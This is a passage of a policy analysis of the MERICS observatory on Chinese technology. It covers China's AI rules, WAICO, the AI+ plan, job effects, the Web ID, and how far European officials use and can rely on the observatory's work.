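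Graylin's account fits the binding rules better. Every Chinese AI rule on the observatory's timeline deals with algorithms that spread content, with AI-generated content or with chatbots for the public. Lu also says China puts only "modest requirements on foundation models", the large general models on which developers build chatbots and other applications. The licensing system can still be strict if the review mainly covers a chatbot's answers. A model could pass a demanding test on political content without anyone checking whether it could help a terrorist. Triolo and the newsletter have better evidence that researchers and diplomats take the larger risks seriously. Arcesati's caution therefore seems right, at least until new rules or research funding follow the speech.

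### China's plans for global AI rules

The speech also marked the start of the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, had signed its founding agreement the day before. No major Western democracy was among them. Xi offered 5,000 training places over five years to people from developing countries.

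In July 2025, MERICS reported that China had released an Action Plan for Global AI Governance and proposed a global cooperation organisation. This news item appears in the April 2026 copy of the dashboard, at the site's German address. By June 2026, a month before WAICO was founded, the item was gone from the English page and the timeline had no entry for it, so the page had nothing about the organisation.

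In *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO*, written for the British think tank Chatham House, Kynge (2026) links China's wish to set the rules for AI to the progress of its models. Schaefer regards WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to sell Chinese AI to developing countries. She wanted to see a broader membership before calling it a success, because earlier Chinese efforts like it had not done especially well. Graylin agrees that the intent is competitive, but points out that the United Nations, like WAICO, wants to provide training and access to computing power, and recommends that Western governments engage with WAICO. The organisation is too new to have a record, so the dispute so far is about its intentions.

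### AI+ and the 2035 goal

The team has written more about AI+ (or AI Plus), the government's plan to put AI to use. The Jamestown Foundation's *‘AI +’ Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* traces it to almost a decade of local experiments. The observatory dates the national initiative to the government's work report of March 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) dates the launch to a party economic conference in December 2024, although the government had already proposed it by then.

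In August 2025 the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, issued a detailed plan for "broad and deep integration" of AI across the economy and society. Its targets are 70 percent penetration of AI devices, agents and applications by 2027, 90 percent by 2030, and an "intelligent economy and society" by 2035.

Wendy Chang's comment of 2 October 2025 called AI+ "a wake-up call for Europe". The comment is part of the observatory's output, since its German page, MERICS's *Chinas Initiative „Künstliche Intelligenz (KI)+“* (2025), carries the logos of the project and the ministry. The embodied AI report later described a possible threat to Europe, in which Chinese robots containing German and Japanese components could make the cars and other goods that Germany and Japan used to make best, at a fraction of the cost. China might eventually replace the imported components too.

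Arcesati was more sceptical in *China's next five-year bet on AI* (February 2026), a comment in MERICS's series on the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 that is not labelled as the observatory's work. She treats the percentages as signals of where officials and companies should direct their efforts. She mainly criticises "techno-solutionism", the party's belief that AI can fix problems from population ageing to climate change. Local governments are short of money, many AI companies struggle to make a profit, and state-owned enterprises may be too rigid to use the technology well. She suggests judging the plan by output per worker in each industry instead of the number of robots installed.

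Arcesati's December 2025 comment for the observatory, *Fusion of AI and healthcare shows China is bullish*, applies the same argument to medicine. The government wants AI to be in common use in primary care by 2030. Arcesati sees real promise in drug discovery, but the health system is short of funds and its primary care is weak. She doubts that most citizens will get advanced treatments while the state favours showy technology over access to care.

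The Carnegie Endowment likewise says AI+ was mostly a rallying signal until the August plan, and advises American policymakers to focus on what China can achieve in practice. But Chang's warning doesn't depend on China meeting its targets, because European manufacturers could lose business even if AI spreads through only a few industries, as long as theirs are among them.

### Jobs

Success in embodied AI could also worsen unemployment. In their report on the technology, Chang and colleagues cite estimates that robots could replace at least 70 percent of China's manufacturing jobs. Nearly 300 million migrant workers, who typically have insecure jobs and no safety net, could be especially vulnerable. Youth unemployment is already around 17 percent, although the AI industry is short of 5 million skilled people.

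The government prefers to talk about AI "empowering" workers. Both the AI+ plan and the new Five-Year Plan call for assessments of AI's effect on jobs, but the report says Xi's administration does not intend to build a welfare state. Several studies it cites conclude that AI will destroy jobs in China much faster than it creates them.

The 70 percent figure has no date and describes what robots could do, which may be far from what employers will find worth paying for. Humanoids are also unlikely to cause mass unemployment soon, judging by the report's own numbers. If all 12,800 made in China in 2025 had gone to factories and worked half as efficiently as people, they would have done the work of about 6,400 workers per shift. Many went to laboratories and training centres instead. Ordinary industrial robots, which China makes in far larger numbers, are the more immediate threat to factory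 jobs.

### The Web ID

The team also writes about digital policy beyond AI. In a comment of 2 December 2025, Chang and Altynay Junusova argue that China's new Web ID "tightens government's grip on online activity". The comment is probably part of the observatory's work, as both authors are on the team and digital connectivity is one of the observatory's subjects, but MERICS's publication list doesn't label it that way.

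The ID is a "web number" linked to a person's real identity. Users can give websites this number instead of their personal details. The Ministry of Public Security introduced it in July 2025 and says it is voluntary, though the China Media Project questions whether it will stay voluntary. State media promote the ID as better protection for personal information, and it may well reduce what private companies know about their users.

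The state, however, could learn more. ARTICLE 19, a free-speech group, warned in *China*, its critique of the draft version, that people who used the ID across different services would give the government access to their entire digital trail. Anonymity was already scarce because every online platform had to check identities, as Liu (2025) explains in *China tightens internet controls with new centralised form of virtual ID*. The new system moves those checks from many companies to one state service, which supports Chang and Junusova's view that it strengthens government control.

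## Do European policymakers use it, and how far can they rely on it?

European governments help pay for the observatory's work and have good access to it, but it is unclear whether the work has changed any of their decisions. They can rely on it more for Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and test, than for chips, because Chinese chipmakers have good reasons to hide what they can do.

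### The gap it was meant to fill

In June 2024, a few months before the launch, Rebecca Arcesati argued in MERICS's *To stand up to US pressure, Europe needs better intelligence* that Europe relied too heavily on the United States for information about Chinese technology. Her example was ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing circuits onto chips. Under American pressure, the Netherlands had stopped ASML from selling its most advanced deep ultraviolet machines to China. Some foreign policy experts saw this as coercion, but Arcesati raised the possibility that the Dutch believed the intelligence the Americans had shown them. Either way, a government without its own experts can't check or challenge the American case.

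She proposed an EU office for technology assessment that would also monitor countries of concern, and conceded that some of its data would have to be classified. In October 2024 she returned to the subject with Tobias Gehrke of the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), in a comment that MERICS published a month after the observatory's launch. They wrote that governments were "flying without radar" when they designed policies to protect sensitive technology, according to Science|Business' *The EU needs 'radically' better technology intelligence, its advisers warn* (2025). Member states compete and don't trust each other enough to share what they know, while companies fear their secrets will leak to competitors. ECFR's *Carbon copy* also describes companies as hesitant to share information with the authorities.

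People outside the think tanks made the same case. Paweł Świeboda, the rapporteur of a group that advises the EU on research, complained that each Commission department assessed its own technologies and nobody had the whole picture. "A dashboard would be ideal," he told Science|Business. In June 2025 the Commission's research department published *Technology monitoring and assessment*, a brief on the weaknesses of EU monitoring compared with the American and Chinese systems.

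The Commission has had its own EU Observatory of Critical Technologies since 2021. It is separate from the MERICS project despite the similar name, focuses on defence and space components, and reports only in confidence. MERICS's observatory is public, which is an advantage for universities and companies, but it covers only China, so it can't show where Europe is weak. Świeboda wanted a public tracker like the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's, which ranks countries in 64 technologies by their highly cited papers, but with patents and market shares added. The MERICS dashboards don't allow such comparisons.

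The project fits the EU's priorities. After publishing its list of critical technologies in October 2023, the Commission began assessing the risks in four areas with the member states: semiconductors, AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. The observatory covers all four. A commentary republished by PubAffairs Bruxelles criticised this shortlist for leaving out clean technology, where China leads. The observatory covers that too.

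### What a risk assessment looks like

The best example of the kind of risk assessment the research minister asked for at the launch is MERICS's *AI entanglements*, a 2023 report that predates the project. The report, written by Arcesati and three colleagues and funded by the German Foreign Office, examines how researchers in Europe and China work together on AI.

The analysts collected 36,951 English-language papers from 2017 to 2022 with at least one author at a European institution and one at a Chinese institution. British institutions took part in about 47 percent of them and German ones in about 12 percent. The analysts then checked the Chinese partners and found that in 16,386 papers, or 44 percent, at least one partner belonged to the Chinese military or had close ties to it.

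That number alone is a poor measure of risk, because many of these papers dealt with harmless subjects such as medicine or the environment. So the analysts searched for keywords connected with biometric surveillance, cybersecurity, information operations and other military uses, and compared the results with a list of institutions that posed a higher risk in each field. They found some clear problems, including a 2022 paper that a researcher at the German military's university in Munich wrote with colleagues from a Chinese army university. It used machine learning to extract data from satellite and aerial images, which an automated targeting system also has to do. Science|Business' *Europe still working with China on military and surveillance uses* cited other examples from the report, including papers on "integrated missile guidance" and on containing the spread of rumours in social networks.

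The analysts also considered what Europe would lose by cutting these ties. Papers that European and Chinese authors wrote together received more citations than European papers in general, and China was ahead in computer vision, one of the most common subjects. They therefore advised governments to manage the risks instead of breaking off cooperation.

The most useful finding for a ministry may be that the German ties are concentrated in a few universities. The Technical University of Munich had 1,348 joint papers, while 370 of the 527 German institutions had fewer than ten. Officials could address much of the exposure by talking to those few.

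The count of military-linked papers is probably too low, because the analysts left Tsinghua University out of the risk assessment although it does important military AI research. A keyword search can't show what a partner does with the results afterwards, and the data end in 2022, before the boom in large language models. The observatory's two long AI reports cover industries and technologies, so a university checking a particular partner will still find the older report more useful.

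### The advice to Europe

Chang and colleagues ended their July 2025 report on self-reliance with seven policy options for Europe. They mainly advised setting priorities before spending heavily on a complete European AI stack. They argued that China accepts a lot of waste in pursuit of strategic goals, and that even with clear plans and generous funding it has struggled for years to make competitive AI chips, so they recommended that Europe build on the parts of the chip supply chain where it is already strong, such as manufacturing equipment.

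Chang and colleagues were more hopeful about applications. European industry has plenty of data, which companies could use to train smaller models for specialised tasks. But Europe lags in the data infrastructure needed to deploy such applications, and they thought this "probably deserves its most urgent attention". They also wanted reforms to attract and keep skilled people.

This is sensible as a general direction, but the case for it is thin. The report's analysis of China has 90 endnotes, while its policy options have none. Chang and colleagues don't estimate how much industrial data European companies would be willing to share, although ECFR's account of corporate secrecy suggests this could be a serious obstacle. They also conclude that state-led approaches have limits, but their evidence is mixed. DeepSeek did well without much help from the state, but the chipmaker SMIC was a major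 beneficiary of state funding. A European government could reasonably conclude that public money works better for factories than for AI models.

They told Europe to decide whether to build Chinese models into its own AI stack, but didn't say which option it should choose. They asked lawmakers and regulators to remember that Chinese developers have to obey the Communist Party's demands on national security and censorship. The right choice may depend on how a company uses the model. A chatbot that runs on servers in China can send users' data there. A European company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers avoids that problem, but still can't check the training data for bias. The question has become more pressing since then because most of the best open-weight models are now Chinese.

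Avoiding Chinese technology would not make Europe independent either. Chang and colleagues warned that reliance on American hardware could expose Europe to shortages or even coercion, while using Huawei's chips might create security risks or violate American export controls. By June 2026, Europeans were rethinking their dependence on American chip designers and cloud companies, Arcesati (2026) noted in *Shepherded by Brussels, Europe awakens to Chinese technology*, her chapter of a report by a network of European think tanks.

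The April 2026 report on embodied AI has much less advice. Chang and colleagues advised European companies to monitor the supply chain for robots, watch for Chinese firms trying to replace Western and Japanese components, and pay attention to how closely China's robot makers work with its car and battery industries. A supplier of precision screws can act on this, perhaps by protecting its know-how or finding other customers. The report offers little to a government deciding whether to subsidise robotics, restrict exports of components or keep some Chinese robots out.

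### What is known about official use

The clearest evidence of official interest is the research ministry's grant for the work. The ministry has bought similar work from MERICS before, and it also funded a series of three reports on corporate innovation in China. *The Trade-offs of Innovating in China in Times of Global Technology Rivalry* (Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter, 2025) completed that series in June 2025. The project's name included the phrase "options for German and European decision-makers". The EU has paid for MERICS research as well, including a paper on the EU's China strategy by García-Herrero and Vasselier (2024) under the Horizon Europe research programme. But a grant only shows that officials wanted a report, and they may never have acted on it.

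There is also good evidence that officials consult MERICS. The institute says it advises the German parliament and government through its research. Thirty-two public-sector members paid it 108,104.66 euros in 2024, about 3,400 euros each on average. Policymakers took part in MERICS's Berlin roundtable on its 2023 report, *AI Entanglements*. Arcesati's June 2026 chapter draws on her conversations with officials in Brussels.

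Most of this evidence is about MERICS as a whole. The best evidence for the observatory itself is the members-only event on the self-reliance report in July 2025. Many members are public bodies, so some officials probably heard about the findings directly from the team.

In June 2025, Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau gave the team's most formal testimony, on Chinese biotechnology, to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. He and Alexander Brown had published MERICS's biotechnology report six weeks earlier. The testimony does not show that European policymakers use the observatory, and the report's connection to the observatory is unconfirmed.

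A citation in a European Parliament, Commission or Bundestag document would show that officials had used the observatory's work in writing, but it is unclear how often such documents cite it by name. Citations of MERICS don't show this, because the institute publishes so much outside the project. For example, *Updating Germany's Security Apparatus* (2025), from the Global Public Policy Institute, another Berlin think tank, cites MERICS's director, Mikko Huotari, and agrees with his general point that Germany lacks public data and shared criteria for judging its dependencies. The University of Marburg passed on a summary of the biotechnology report by MERICS, which suggests that the work reaches universities.

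It would be harder still to show that the observatory changed a decision. EU policy has moved in the direction the observatory's analysts favour. The EU has excluded Chinese organisations from large parts of Horizon Europe, and in December 2025 the Commission published a plan for economic security that treats companies as crucial sources of information. Arcesati had called for involving industry in technology assessment a year and a half earlier. But the Commission had plenty of reasons to act without the observatory. Świeboda's group, ECFR and the Commission's own research department were also pressing for better intelligence, and a dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia had just disrupted European car production.

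### A more secretive China

The team's material is getting harder to collect. In January 2025 China's Ministry of Science and Technology renamed many of its departments so that their titles no longer describe what they do. The "Department of Basic Research", for example, became "Department I". Hmaidi reported this in MERICS's *Greater secrecy in science and tech makes China's progress harder to decipher* (March 2025) and compared the secrecy around technology to that of the military. *China Refocuses Its Science and Technology Ecosystem on Innovation and Security*, a 2025 advisory from the Hoover Institution and Texas A&M University, also lists "greater secrecy and obfuscation" among the changes in Chinese science.

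Policy is probably easier to follow than technical progress. The government has to tell thousands of local officials and companies what it wants, so some of its plans will always become public, while a chip factory doesn't have to publish how many of its chips work. Another MERICS report similarly says that the party's regular policymaking cycle still gives careful readers important signals.

The self-reliance report cites official Chinese documents for government plans, but parts of its chip section depend on press reports and even on what Chang and colleagues call "credible rumors" that Huawei had chips made in Taiwan in breach of export controls. They are open about this, and many of their endnotes link to archived copies, so readers can still check a Chinese source after the original disappears. Policymakers should still treat the chip figures as estimates. Those with access to classified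 intelligence can compare the figures against it, which most universities and companies can't do.

### Independence from the funder

The research ministry funds work meant to inform its decisions, which raises the question of whether it can influence the results. MERICS says that clients, partners and members have no influence on its strategic planning or research findings. *AI Entanglements* (Arcesati, Chang and colleagues, 2023) adds that MERICS accepts no funding that seeks to control the direction, content or findings of its research, and that it keeps sole editorial control.

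These are the institute's assurances, but the contents of that report support them. The Foreign Office paid for the report, yet one of its most embarrassing examples was the paper from the German military's own university. A government that could control the findings would probably have wanted it removed. The team's advice also varies by technology. In June 2024, Groenewegen-Lau called for an end to European quantum research with China, but less than a year later he and Brown saw more room for cooperation in biotechnology than in some other critical fields. Analysts who wrote what a cautious ministry wanted to hear would be less likely to make such distinctions.

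A funder can still influence research through the questions it pays for. A project on critical technologies and the risks of cooperation will produce more about dangers than about missed opportunities, even if every finding is accurate. MERICS also has a financial interest when its analysts say that Europe needs better intelligence on China, because it sells that intelligence. The EU's advisers reached the same conclusion, so the argument is probably right, but readers should keep this interest in mind when the institute seeks money for a successor project.

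The Chinese government has attacked the institute much more harshly. When it imposed sanctions on MERICS and others, it accused them of maliciously spreading lies and disinformation. The accusation was part of China's retaliation against the EU, so it is poor evidence about the quality of MERICS's research.

### The Chinese sanctions

The sanctions banned ten people and four organisations from entering China, according to the European Parliament's *China lifts sanctions against MEPs*. In spring 2025 China lifted them for sitting members of the Parliament but not for MERICS, according to Table.Media's *Why the EU remains cautious despite partial lifting of Chinese sanctions* (2025). China only partially eased its sanctions on MERICS that July. It is unclear whether all MERICS analysts can now travel to China for research.

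The team therefore prepared the self-reliance report, published that same month, without normal access to the country. This matters less for software than for factories, because analysts in Berlin can read a model's technical paper but can't visit a chip plant or talk informally with its engineers. They did have other sources. Chang and colleagues mention investors who spoke privately about the inefficiency of state capital, and Groenewegen-Lau and Jacob Gunter based the first two reports in their series on surveys and interviews with European companies in China. Those companies know the market well, though they may see it differently from their Chinese competitors.

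Contact with Chinese institutes has continued since the easing. In December 2025, EU & China Think-Tank Exchanges (2025) published a paper by Arcesati on cooperation over advanced AI, alongside one on data governance by the Center for China and Globalization, a Chinese think tank. But some obstacles remain even when travel is permitted. In June 2026, MERICS staff and Jessica Batke of ChinaFile held a workshop in Berlin on the new risks for people who study China. Their recommendations for working safely appeared that October, according to ChinaFile's *Secure Research on and in China* (2026).

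Regaining access could also make analysts more cautious, since China could take it away again. There is little sign of such caution so far. Since July 2025, the team has criticised China's Web ID as a tool of government control and published a long report on the military uses of China's satellite internet.
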